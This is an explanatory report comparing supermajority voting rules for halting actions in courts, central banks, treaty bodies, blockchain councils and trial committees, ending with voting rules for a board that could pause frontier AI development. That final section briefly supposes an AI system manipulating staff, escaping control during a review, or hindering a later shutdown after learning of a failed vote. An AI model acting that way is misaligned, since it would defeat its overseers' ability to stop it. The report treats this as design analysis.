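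In several of these cases, someone else later did what the blocked majority had wanted. A federal court found North Dakota's abortion ban unconstitutional. In 1968 a minority of three Nebraska judges saved a law that let a state board make sterilisation a condition for leaving a mental institution. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear a woman's appeal against the law, but the legislature amended it before the Court could rule. A high threshold is tolerable in state courts partly because a federal court may correct the result. A board that has nobody above it, or whose superior needs months to act, has no such protection if it fails to order a necessary halt.

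### Mexico and the Dominican Republic

Mexico's Supreme Court needed eight of its eleven votes to strike down a law for everyone. It also needed eight in some disputes between levels of government where the ruling bound only the parties. Six votes were enough when someone challenged the same law through an *amparo*, an individual complaint that protects only the person who brings it. A majority of six or seven could therefore exempt anyone who sued but could not strike down the law.

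This arrangement limits the harm from falling one or two votes short. Turkey's funding cut had a similar effect, but since 2010 it has required the same two-thirds majority as closure. When a body sets a high threshold for its strongest measure, a lower threshold for a weaker one lets more majorities take some action.

Mexico's court fell short of the votes needed to strike down a provision in about 137 (10.1 per cent) of the 1,357 cases that Rivera León counted between 1995 and 2022. This figure exaggerates the threshold's effect, because one case may challenge many provisions and is counted if the vote on any of them was blocked. After considering the importance of the provisions that survived, he found that the threshold made a significant difference in under 6 per cent of cases in which the court reviewed laws in the abstract. In disputes between levels of government, the threshold kept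 a provision in force in 16 of 690 decisions.

In the Dominican Republic's constitutional court, a case stays open until nine of the thirteen members agree on a result. The court doesn't publish how often it fails to reach nine votes. Rivera León estimated a maximum by comparing the number of judgments the court issued with the number of cases it received in each year from 2013 to 2022. On average, the court issued 7.97 per cent fewer judgments per year than it received cases.

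Over the whole period, the court issued 6,116 judgments for 6,863 new cases, a shortfall of 10.9 per cent. Neither this shortfall nor the earlier figure is a true maximum, because a case that stalls one year and gets nine votes the next doesn't add to the final shortfall. Both also include cases that were late for other reasons. The country's Supreme Court, which decides by majority, had a shortfall of about 24 per cent in 2023, so the backlog is poor evidence that the nine-vote rule obstructs the court that uses it.

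### Comparing the rates

The table gives Rivera León's rates for twelve voting rules, ordered by the share of votes each rule requires. The counts for Mexico and for Peru since 2004 are calculated from the percentages. For the Dominican Republic and Peru's earliest tribunal, which needed a supermajority for any decision, the rate measures cases left undecided.

| Court and period | Votes needed | Cases in which the vote fell short | Rate |
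|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic, 1993–2015 | 9 of 15 | Estimated | 1.9–5.4% |
| Peru, 1982–1992 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 15 | 33.3% |
| South Korea | 6 of 9 | – | 7.1% |
| Dominican Republic, 2013–2022 | 9 of 13 | Estimated | Under 8% |
| Czechoslovakia, 1920–1938 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 47 | 2.1% |
| Nebraska, 1992–2022 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 260 | 0.8% |
| Peru, 2004–2023 | 5 of 7 | About 30 of 489 | 6.1% |
| Mexico, 1995–2022 | 8 of 11 | About 137 of 1,357 | 10.1% |
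| North Dakota, 1992–2022 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 144 | 2.8% |
| Chile | 8 of 10 | – | 28.5% |
| Ohio, to 1936 | 6 of 7 | 10 of 189 | 5.3% |
| Peru, 1996–1998 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 17 | 17.6% |

Rivera León found almost no relationship between the share of votes required and the rate of failure. In his calculation, differences in the threshold account for less than 1 per cent of the variation between courts. He concludes that a high threshold doesn't paralyse a court by itself but may in combination with other things, such as frequent absences.

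The calculation depends heavily on the Peruvian tribunal of 1982 to 1992, which heard only 15 such cases and was always short of members. Without it, the threshold accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation. This is still weak evidence of a relationship, because only eleven rules remain and the rates for Chile and for Peru in the 1990s are far higher than the rest. The safest reading is that differences between courts hide whatever effect the threshold has. Within one court, if the judges vote as before, a higher threshold may block more majorities but cannot block fewer.

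Rates of a few per cent understate the effect of a higher threshold, because they divide by all the cases that a court reviews, including the many in which most judges think the law is valid. In the error-cost calculations for a board of seven, at least four members vote to halt in 7.5 per cent of cases, and at least five do so in 3.7 per cent. A five-vote rule therefore blocks a majority in nearly 4 per cent of cases, which is lower than Ohio's rate, but it prevents half of all the halts that a majority wants. Judging a threshold requires comparing the blocked majorities with the laws that the court did strike down, and the rates above leave those out.

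The mix of cases also differs from court to court. North Dakota's supreme court must hear most appeals that reach it, and Jerod Tufte, one of its judges, told Rivera León that many of these are ordinary disputes on which everyone can agree. A court that picks its own cases tends to pick divisive ones, so the same threshold would block it more often. Mexico's court faced hundreds of challenges from the opposition between 2018 and 2022, when the government was threatening to add judges and cut the court's budget. Some observers regarded three of its eleven judges as openly loyal to the president, and those three needed only one more vote to save a law.

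Judges also work to reach the required number of votes. In North Dakota, judges sometimes know six weeks before a hearing that they will write the opinion, and Tufte said he uses that time to study the case closely when a law's validity is at issue. Jiří Zemánek, a former Czech constitutional judge, remembered perhaps ten blocked majorities in his term and described the rule as a reason to look for common ground. A count of failed votes would miss cases where the threshold changed the outcome because a fifth judge joined four colleagues only after they narrowed their ruling.

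The rates also can't capture how the voting rule changes behavior. A judge who expects to fall short of the required votes may not propose striking down a law at all, and a legislature that knows the court needs extra votes may pass bolder laws.

The places that adopt high thresholds are not a random sample either. Ohio's delegates wanted to restrain a court they distrusted, and the Peruvian rule of the 1990s was meant to disable a court. In North Dakota, by contrast, the farmers' movement that supported the threshold had already helped to elect three of the five judges, so it had little to fear from the court. Long dominance by one party may also have given North Dakota and Nebraska like-minded judges, who would seldom split four to three under any rule. The two states' low rates may reflect this more than the design of the threshold.

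Even a perfect count of blocked majorities would not answer Worthington's second question, because it would not show whether the threshold had prevented a wrongful halt or a justified one. That depends on the merits of the law, which the vote alone doesn't establish. The threshold protected workers' compensation in Ohio and compulsory sterilisation in Nebraska, and the count would record each as one case.

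### The case for requiring more than a majority

In *A core case for supermajority rules in constitutional adjudication*, Caviedes (2022) argues that constitutional courts should need a supermajority to strike down laws. The argument assumes that there are real standards for judging whether a law is constitutional, and that where people reasonably disagree, a law should count as valid until shown otherwise. It applies only to some systems of constitutional review, and only in well-functioning democracies.

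Given those assumptions, Caviedes offers three reasons to require a supermajority. It may make judges more accurate, both mathematically and by improving their discussions. It may strengthen a court's reputation by showing that its judges agree. It also puts into practice the presumption that laws are valid.

The claim about accuracy fits the error-cost formula if most challenged laws are valid, but with other error rates or costs the formula gives a threshold below a majority. Caviedes accepts that a threshold can be too high and suggests lowering it, but, as Rivera León notes, doesn't say what the right number is.

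The evidence on how supermajority rules affect judges' discussions is thin. Accounts from North Dakota and the Czech Republic suggest that judges work harder to agree, but these accounts come from judges describing their own courts. Ohio's judges evaded a similar rule and openly complained about it. Rivera León says that nobody has yet tested whether supermajority rules make courts more deliberative, which would require comparing them with similar courts that decide by majority.

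The effect on a court's reputation probably depends on whether enough judges vote to strike down the law. A law that falls by six votes to one looks more clearly unconstitutional than one that falls by four to three. But when five of seven judges reject a law and it survives, the public learns that most of the court thinks it invalid. Ohio's court made this worse by explaining such results in only a paragraph or two. In Mexico, both groups of judges publish their reasons, and politicians can see that a law may fall in later individual cases.

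Caviedes answers three objections. The first is that too many unconstitutional laws would survive. The low rates in Nebraska and North Dakota are some evidence against this, though a small share of all cases may be a large share of the laws that a majority would strike down. Another objection is that the rule would prevent some decisions that a given person thinks correct. Every threshold does this, including a majority, so the objection is persuasive only with an estimate of the wrong decisions that the rule also prevents.

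The remaining objection, that governments could use such rules to erode a democracy, is harder to dismiss. Limiting the argument to well-functioning democracies excludes cases like Peru's under Fujimori, but a voting rule may long outlast the conditions that justified it. Mexico's rule dated from 1994, more than twenty years before the clashes between its court and its government.

The argument applies to oversight boards only as far as the presumption of validity does. Judges have a reason to hesitate before striking down a law, because an elected legislature approved it. A company that starts a risky activity on its own authority has no such mandate, so a drafter who wants a high threshold for halting it has to justify that threshold by the harm a wrongful halt would do.

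## What regulators, treaty bodies and software councils have done in emergencies

Some financial, treaty and software bodies have to decide in hours or days, while a court can spend months on a case. Some members may be unreachable or undecided when the deadline passes, so the default outcome can matter as much as the number of votes required.

### Emergency loans in the euro area

When a bank in the euro area runs short of cash, its national central bank can lend it money through emergency liquidity assistance. The European Central Bank (ECB) doesn't make these loans, but its Governing Council can stop them with two-thirds of the votes cast. Article 14.4 of the European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) lets national central banks take on functions of their own, such as this lending, unless the Council finds by that majority that a function interferes with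 the joint tasks of the euro area's central banks.

Since 2015 the ECB's Governing Council has had 21 votes, six for the Executive Board and 15 that rotate among the national governors. If everyone votes, stopping the lending takes 14 votes, so eight members can block a halt. The quorum is also 14, and at a meeting of that size ten votes would be enough. The ECB's *Statement on New York Times articles* (2014) described a stricter rule, under which at least two-thirds "of the Governing Council" must see interference, so ten votes would never be enough.

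The statement concerned Cyprus, where the ECB had used the power as a threat. On Thursday 21 March 2013, when Cyprus had no agreed rescue plan, the ECB's *Governing Council decision on Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (2013) kept emergency lending at its current level until the following Monday. After that, the Council would consider lending only if a European Union and International Monetary Fund programme was in place to make the banks solvent. Finance ministers approved a bailout early that Monday, and the Council then "decided not to object" to further lending, according to Xinhua's *ECB continues to provide emergency credit to Cyprus* (2013).

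The announcement implied that the lending needed the Council's approval, although in law it would have continued unless two-thirds objected. A body can reverse the default in practice this way if everyone believes it has enough votes to act. If eight or nine governors had said publicly that they would vote against stopping the lending, the deadline would have put much less pressure on Cyprus.

The ECB's Governing Council partly stopped emergency lending to Greek banks in 2015. On Sunday 28 June, after the Greek government had called a referendum and its rescue programme had not been extended, the Council kept the ceiling on this lending at Friday's level, according to the ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level* (2015). The banks could keep what they had borrowed but couldn't borrow more to replace the cash that depositors were withdrawing, and the government closed them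 the next day. Jens Weidmann, the head of Germany's central bank, voted against even this much support, but a large majority favoured it, according to a newspaper report cited in Reuters' *Buba Chief voted no to ECB funds for Greek banks* (2015). The ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained* (2015) reports that the Council kept the ceiling unchanged again on 6 July and changed the discounts on the banks' collateral.

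A freeze at the current level can do much of the damage of a full stop to a bank that loses deposits every day, even though it is formally mild and easy to reverse. The Council said it was ready to reconsider.

The ECB's *Agreement on emergency liquidity assistance* (2024) allows a national central bank to lend a bank or banking group more than €2 billion unless the Council prohibits the loan within 24 hours of being notified of the plan. The Executive Board first decides whether the Council needs to consider the loan. A central bank that wants certainty can ask the Council to promise, by a two-thirds vote, not to object to loans up to a certain ceiling for a short period.

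The agreement therefore makes it hard for the Council either to prohibit loans or to clear them in advance. If 11 of the 21 voting members favour the lending and ten oppose it, the Council can do neither. The lending then continues one loan at a time, and each large loan is open to objection for a day. Lending may continue beyond 12 months only if the Council has declined to object, and the national governor must then justify it in a letter every month.

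### When a majority rule works like a supermajority

The European Union's statute has the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) decide ordinary business, including interest rates, by simple majority. In *Monetary Policy by Committee* (2010), Alessandro Riboni and Francisco Ruge-Murcia asked whether central banks really decide that way. They estimated which of four committee models best fitted the interest-rate decisions of the ECB, the US Federal Reserve, the Bank of England, the Bank of Canada and Sweden's Riksbank. In the first model the median member gets her way, in the second the chair dictates, in the third the chair controls what the others vote on, and in the fourth, the consensus model, any change needs a supermajority.

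In the consensus model, a committee can leave the rate alone even when most members want to change it, and can make smaller changes than it would under simple majority. Suppose seven members want rates of 2, 2.25, 2.5, 2.75, 3, 3.25 and 3.5 per cent, and a change needs five votes. If the current rate is anywhere between 2.5 and 3 per cent, no five members want to move it in the same direction, so it stays where it is. If the current rate is 2 per cent, five members will support an increase, but only up to 2.5. Under simple majority, the committee would raise it to 2.75, the median member's preferred rate.

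The consensus model fitted the decisions of all five banks best, even though their formal procedures differ. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia concluded that the committees share unwritten rules. The inference is indirect, because a committee whose members all prefer gradual changes would also hold rates steady for long periods. But if it is right, a board whose charter requires four of seven votes may in practice act only with five or six when its members value unanimity.

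### The American power over firms that threaten stability

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which is chaired by the Treasury Secretary and whose members include the heads of the US financial regulators. Under the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking*, the Federal Reserve's Board can act against a bank with at least $250 billion in assets, or another financial company that it supervises, if it finds that the company poses a "grave threat" to financial stability and two-thirds of the Council's voting members then serving approve. When all ten voting seats are filled, approval requires seven votes, so four members can block the action.

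The Board can restrict the company's mergers and products, impose conditions on its activities or order it to end them. It can make the company sell assets only if it finds those measures would be inadequate. Every measure requires the same two-thirds vote, so Congress limited forced asset sales, the most drastic measure, with a legal test instead of a higher threshold. The Turkish party cases showed that a legal test leaves more room for interpretation than a count of votes.

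The procedure is slow for an emergency power. The company has 30 days from receiving notice to request a hearing, and the Board must hold it within another 30 days, then announce its decision within 60 days. A contested case could therefore last 120 days, and an uncontested one 60. The grave-threat section has no emergency exception like the one in the section of the U.S. Code on payment and clearing systems, which lets two-thirds of the serving members, including the chair, waive or change the hearing requirements to deal with an immediate threat.

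No company is known to have faced a grave-threat order, so the closest recorded precedent is the Council's use of its power to place firms under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Counsel Stack's *U.S. nonbank financial companies supervised by the Board of Governors* reproduces the rule, which requires votes in favor from two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair. The Treasury Secretary is the chair and therefore has a veto. In 2013 the Council designated the insurer Prudential by seven votes to two, when seven was the minimum required. It designated another insurer, MetLife, in 2014, but a federal judge overturned that decision in 2016.

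The Council has rarely used its other powers either. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* found that the Council had formally recommended reforms to a regulator only once in 15 years, on money market funds in 2012. The two-thirds rule alone can't explain this, since the regulators on the Council can also act separately under their own laws.

### Two treaties with opposite defaults

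Arms-control inspections offer the clearest comparison of the two defaults, though they aren't halts. Under one treaty an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, while the other requires a vote to start it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The two states concerned can't take part. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them vote for it, abstain or don't vote.

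The nuclear test ban treaty, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), has the reverse arrangement. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must vote for an on-site inspection within 96 hours of the request, so 22 members can block one by voting against it or staying away.

Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead if at least 11 of the council's 41 members (27 per cent) do not vote against it. Under the test ban treaty, at least 30 of 51 members (59 per cent) must vote for it. A request that splits either council evenly would therefore lead to an inspection under the first treaty but not the second. Both treaties have other ways to discourage frivolous requests. The test ban council can charge the requesting state for the preparations and suspend its right to make requests or to sit on the council.

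Once a test ban inspection has begun, the inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all members, 26 of 51, votes within 72 hours to end it. An absence, which counted against approving the inspection, now counts in favour of continuing it. If exactly 30 members approved the inspection and the other 21 opposed it, five of the 30 would have to change sides to end it.

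The inspectors need votes in favour from 26 of the 51 members to drill, or to stay for up to 70 days beyond the normal 60. If they recommend ending the inspection early, it ends unless two-thirds of all members, or 34, vote to reject the recommendation. The drafters thus gave the inspectors' judgement more weight when it favoured leaving than when it favoured more intrusive work.

None of these rules has been used in a real case. The test ban treaty has not entered into force, according to the CTBTO's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* page. The chemical weapons treaty, which an organisation called the OPCW carries out, has been in force since 1997, but no state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have instead asked the OPCW for missions set up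 case by case, in Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere.

No inspection has taken place in 28 years under a rule that makes inspections almost impossible to block. The voting rule can't be the reason, because no state has requested one. A state may hold back because an accusation damages relations, or because an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass it. The vote may not be the slowest step either, since a body can decide within 12 hours and still wait days for its inspectors to arrive. The OPCW reported that 51 of the 193 member states had yet to name the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and that 107 had sent no information about radio frequencies.

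### Suspending a state, and what an abstention does

On 7 April 2022, the UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Three days earlier, after reports of killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, the United States had announced that it would seek the suspension. The 2006 resolution that created the Council allows a two-thirds majority of Assembly members "present and voting" to suspend a Council member for gross and systematic violations of human rights.

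Under the Assembly's rules, members that abstain count as not voting, so the total was 117 votes and the suspension needed 78. If abstentions had counted, the suspension would have needed 117 of 175 votes and would have failed.

In April 2021, the OPCW's member states suspended Syria's voting rights and its right to hold office after prolonged non-compliance, according to the American think tank FDD (2025). The decision again needed two-thirds of those voting, and it passed by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions.

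| Share voting to suspend, by method of counting | Russia, 2022 | Syria, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes and no votes only | 79% | 85% |
| Abstentions included | 53% | 64% |
| All member states | 48% | 45% |

Both suspensions passed easily under the actual rule and would have failed under either alternative. But some abstaining states might have voted differently if abstaining had helped block them. Russia had warned that it would regard even an abstention as unfriendly, so some governments may have abstained to avoid angering either side, and they would have had no neutral choice if abstentions had counted.

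The UN General Assembly could legally reverse its suspensions of Russia and Libya from the Human Rights Council. Russia announced on the day of the vote to suspend it that it was leaving the Council, which ended any prospect of restoring its seat during that term. Libya, suspended by consensus in March 2011, got its seat back that November after a change of government.

According to SNHR, a Syrian human-rights group, the 2021 decision suspending Syria's rights in the OPCW said they would return once the director-general confirmed that the country had completed all the measures demanded in July 2020. By 29 June 2026, 19 of the 26 issues that OPCW staff had raised were still unresolved. The OPCW nevertheless reinstated Syria's rights in July, AP reported, after the new government opened sites to inspectors and declared more of the old stockpile.

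Holding to a strict condition for lifting the suspension would have punished the wrong people in this case, because the government that had earned the suspension was gone. The case also shows that such a condition does little to bind the body that wrote it. If drafters want a test to control when a halt ends, they have to ensure that an ordinary vote can't override it.

### Software that counts the votes

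Some blockchain networks, which keep shared records of who owns digital money, let a small council act in an emergency. The council usually works through a *multi-signature* program. Each member holds a secret digital key, and the program carries out an instruction once it has valid signatures from k of the n keys. There is no chair or quorum, and a missing signature has the same effect whether the member is asleep, has lost her key or disagrees. The threshold is therefore always counted against the full membership, and nobody can reinterpret it during a crisis.

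Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the larger Ethereum blockchain, has a Security Council of 12 people elected by holders of its token. Any nine of them can sign to change the network's software immediately. Undoing a change this way also takes nine signatures, so if exactly nine members approved it, at least six of them would have to change their minds. Token holders can also reverse the council's decision through an ordinary vote, which takes weeks.

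In April 2026, an attacker stole about $290 million in tokens from KelpDAO, a service built on Ethereum. Within three days, the Arbitrum council had moved about $70 million in related funds on its network to an address that the thief couldn't control, while the rest of the network kept running. The dispute that followed was over the council's power to move money without the signature of the key that held it. Supporters replied that the funds were stolen and that the council had acted narrowly. Nine of the council's 12 members must agree before it can use this power. That threshold is high, but it doesn't limit what the members can do once they agree, which may matter more to users who worry about overreach.

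In 2024, ZKsync, a similar network, introduced different voting thresholds for short and long halts. Three of its 12 council members could freeze the network for 12 hours, and nine could freeze it for seven days or lift a freeze early. If its members were as reliable as those in the earlier examples, three or more would vote to freeze in almost every real emergency but also in 44 per cent of false alarms. Nine or more would almost never vote to freeze in a false alarm, but would do so in only 49 per cent of real emergencies. Like the two-day stop in the earlier example, the short freeze gives the full council time to vote.

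Blockchains without a council can still halt transactions. On Sui, validators, the operators who confirm transactions, must approve a transfer with about two-thirds of the voting power, so a group holding a little over a third can freeze an address by ignoring its transactions. In May 2025, a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, a cryptocurrency exchange on Sui. Validators froze about $160 million within hours, but the thief had already moved the other $60 million to Ethereum. A week later, a vote with about 91 per cent support let the network move the frozen money back without the thief's signature. Critics objected that validators could use the same powers against any user.

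In November 2025, thieves took more than $100 million from Balancer, another exchange. To guard against misuse of its power to pause trading pools, Balancer had made that power expire a limited time after each pool opened. Many of the pools under attack were too old to pause, and no number of signatures could extend the deadline. Validators on Berachain, one of the affected networks, halted the entire network and later recovered about $12.8 million.

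Thefts like these take minutes, while collecting nine signatures can take hours or days. A council can save whatever the thief has not yet moved, but even with the best possible threshold, it will usually act too late to prevent the theft.

### Medical trials and statistical boundaries

Large medical trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who look at the results during the trial. Neither the patients nor the researchers treating them can see these results. The committee can recommend stopping if the treatment is clearly harmful or clearly beneficial, or if the trial is unlikely to show an effect. The trial's sponsor or steering committee decides whether to stop, and without a recommendation the trial normally continues.

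Committees usually try to reach agreement without a vote. Under a model charter that the DAMOCLES Study Group published in *The Lancet* in 2005, members should make every effort to be unanimous and may vote if they can't. The study group advises against routinely reporting the vote, because a split could reveal something about the results.

A formal supermajority would do little for such a committee. The members all see the same data, so a misleading chance result would mislead all of them. If a committee checked the results for a useless treatment five times, and stopped the trial whenever a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, it would wrongly declare an effect in about 14 per cent of trials.

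Trial designers therefore fix a *stopping boundary* in advance, which sets how strong the evidence must be at each check. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming devised a common version. With five equally spaced checks, it allows a trial to stop at the first check only if chance would produce so large a difference no more than about once in 200,000 trials. The requirement loosens to about once in 800 at the second check and once in 24 at the fifth. This keeps the overall chance of a false finding across the five checks at 5 per cent.

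The trial's stopping boundary filters out errors that all the members share, which a voting threshold can't do here. The boundary requires the strongest evidence at the start, because early results come from few patients and vary widely. An escalating threshold works in the opposite direction, making a halt harder to sustain the longer it lasts.

In 2002 the monitoring committee for the Women's Health Initiative, an American study of hormone treatment after menopause, recommended stopping a trial of oestrogen plus progestin in 16,608 women. Breast cancer cases had crossed the boundary for harm, and an overall measure of health also pointed to more harm than benefit. The trial ended after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. In a companion trial of oestrogen alone, no boundary had been crossed and the committee couldn't agree on whether to stop, so the National Institutes of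 Health, which funded the trial, made the decision and ended it in early 2004.

A stopped trial is hard to restart even when the treatment turns out to be safe. Patients learn which treatment they were taking and switch to others, so the researchers can't simply resume the comparison.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the rules and what happens when a vote falls short.

| Decision | Votes needed | If the vote fails | Time allowed or taken | Reversal |
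|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB prohibits emergency loans | Two-thirds of votes cast | Lending continues | 24 hours for large loans | Council can reconsider, but a bank may already have failed |
| US regulators act against a firm | Two-thirds of serving voting members, plus the Federal Reserve | Firm carries on | 60 to 120 days | Conditions can end, but asset sales are hard to undo |
| Chemical weapons council stops an inspection | 31 of 41 | Inspection goes ahead | 12 hours | A state can make a new request |
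| Test ban council starts an inspection | 30 of 51 | No inspection | 96 hours | 26 votes can end it after the progress report |
| UN suspends a state from the Human Rights Council | Two-thirds of yes and no votes | State keeps its seat | Three days for Russia | Assembly can restore the seat |
| OPCW suspends a state's rights | Two-thirds of yes and no votes | State keeps its rights | Nine months after its demands to Syria | Restored after five years |
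| Arbitrum council acts | 9 of 12 | Network runs as before | Under three days in 2026 | Nine signatures or a token-holder vote |
| ZKsync council freezes briefly | 3 of 12 | Network runs as before | As fast as three can sign | Ends after 12 hours |
| Sui validators freeze an address | Just over a third of voting power | Transfers go through | Hours in 2025 | Validators can accept transfers again |
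| Trial committee recommends stopping | Consensus, or a majority | Trial continues | At scheduled or urgent reviews | Rarely possible |
| Central bank changes its interest rate | Usually a majority, often more in practice | Rate stays the same | At each meeting | At a later meeting |

The 12-hour and 24-hour deadlines both belong to rules under which something continues unless a supermajority stops it. Such a rule is easy to operate because the loan or inspection continues if the council can't assemble in time. It suits cases where a mistaken intervention is the greater worry. It would be a poor choice for a dangerous activity, which would continue whenever too few members responded.

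The ZKsync rule largely avoids this problem by letting three members impose a short freeze, and the test ban treaty partly avoids it by changing the default once an inspection is under way. Most of the other bodies must assemble a large majority in time to prevent harm. The ECB did so over a weekend in 2015, but its members were already following the Greek crisis closely. The chemical weapons council would need 31 votes from about 39 governments within 12 hours, possibly overnight and about a site few of them had heard of.

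## Writing the voting rule for a board that could pause frontier AI development

Plans for a body that could pause frontier AI development (the training and testing of the most capable models) tend to describe its powers in more detail than its voting rule. A few discuss how many people must agree.

### Proposals that discuss the vote

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has brought the most advanced AI development into one project. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by instructing a designated colleague, who stays away from the model so that it can't manipulate them. The person who stopped the run might then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. A credible threat would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would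 decide whether to extend the halt. The president could also order a halt alone.

One person can therefore start a halt, but only more senior people can make it last. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that saboteurs could exploit this. Her alternative is to let staff request a halt and require the compliance or risk team to review the request quickly. This is safe only if a system can't escape control during the review.

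She suggests simple majorities for reversible board decisions and supermajorities for consequential ones, such as resuming training after a pause, but does not specify the fraction. A supermajority would also have to approve each model at several checkpoints, such as before training, after the first stage of training, before internal use and before the model gets new permissions.

These votes permit an activity, so a high threshold makes halts easier. On the board of seven from the earlier calculations, requiring five approvals would stop a safe model 15 per cent of the time at each checkpoint. If members judged each model afresh at all four checkpoints, the board would stop 47 per cent of safe models at least once. Hastings-Woodhouse expects frequent stops because she doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing safety case for very advanced models.

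Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, contrast two rules for shutting down an AI system that several parties oversee. One requires every overseer to agree, and the other lets any overseer order a shutdown alone. They think each might suit some systems. Individual shutdown powers restrain overseers willing to take risks that the others reject, but if the powers are used too often, the system becomes useless and nobody has a reason to share control of it. An overseer could also abuse the power by threatening to shut down a system that society depends on.

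Critch and Krueger also describe a danger that ordinary committees don't face. A member who suspects that a system is misaligned may hesitate to propose a shutdown, because if the vote fails and the system learns of it, it may make a later shutdown harder. This is a reason to keep discussions off any system the board oversees and to make the first halt easy to order.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider votes among states. Their proposal would attach a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip to enforce agreed rules. In the basic version, every state in a small group of approvers must sign a new set of rules. Each set expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and the chips lock if nobody has replaced or extended it. A smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the existing rules.

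The default here is a halt, so the number of signatures needed for an extension matters a great deal. If one is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. If two of three approvers must sign, any two could refuse until the third made concessions. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could fall back to a restrictive set of basic rules instead of locking. This would make a failed vote less damaging, though early versions of the technology probably couldn't do it.

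Aarne and Petrie also consider letting k of n votes change the rules, with some states holding more votes than others. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the case that such a rule would keep any single party from imposing excessive restrictions. Aarne and Petrie worry that several states could combine against one, and expect major states to demand enough votes each to block changes. They put that number at n − k, but it should be n − k + 1. If a change needs seven of ten votes, a state with three can't block it because the others hold the remaining seven, so it needs four.

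For boards that oversee a single company, Schuett and colleagues list options without recommending a number. They note that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, decides by a majority of the members present. It gives at least two days' notice of a remote meeting unless an emergency is imminent. Schuett and colleagues also mention a rule under which a company's directors could override its ethics board by the same majority the ethics board had reached. A decision to halt a model by five votes to two would then be harder to override than one made by four to three.

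### Proposals that leave the number open

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a national regulator that would license large training runs and an AI Safety Board that could order the regulator to shut models down. The plan doesn't specify the board's size, its quorum or how many votes it would need to issue such an order.

In *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development "when needed". They didn't mention a pause or propose members or a voting rule. OpenAI has since promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop".

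OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets a default in favour of release when an evaluation is late. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but couldn't block their release. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make a halt the default. Their agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Its Executive Council would start with the United States and China and stay small so that it could act quickly. If relaxing the limits requires both votes, either country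 can keep the halt in place. But if tightening them also requires both, either can block stricter limits that the council may need as training methods improve.

The companies' own oversight bodies are no clearer about voting thresholds. In September 2024, OpenAI described a safety and security committee of four directors that could delay a model's release, but didn't say how many votes a delay requires. If the committee decides by majority, a delay needs three votes, so two members can block it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't vote on training. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, choose some of the directors and gain the power to choose a majority over time. Shareholders can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. The required share rises as the trust gains power, which protects the trustees, but Anthropic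 didn't give the percentages in its 2023 announcement.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Such a committee could hold the power to pause development, but its effect would depend on the voting rule each company gave it.

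### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In the best-known use of a safety-minded board's power, which concerned a person rather than a model, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It didn't publish a vote count, but the other four directors all supported the removal. Four is the smallest majority of six, so any one of them could have prevented the removal.

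Those four votes were enough only because the board had vacancies. It had nine members at the start of 2023, when a majority would have been five, but three directors left during the year and nobody replaced them.

The decision lasted less than a week. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed their letter. The other three still had a majority because Altman and Brockman had left the board, but they gave way because the company might have collapsed. On 21 November they agreed to bring Altman back under a new board, which kept only one of the four directors.

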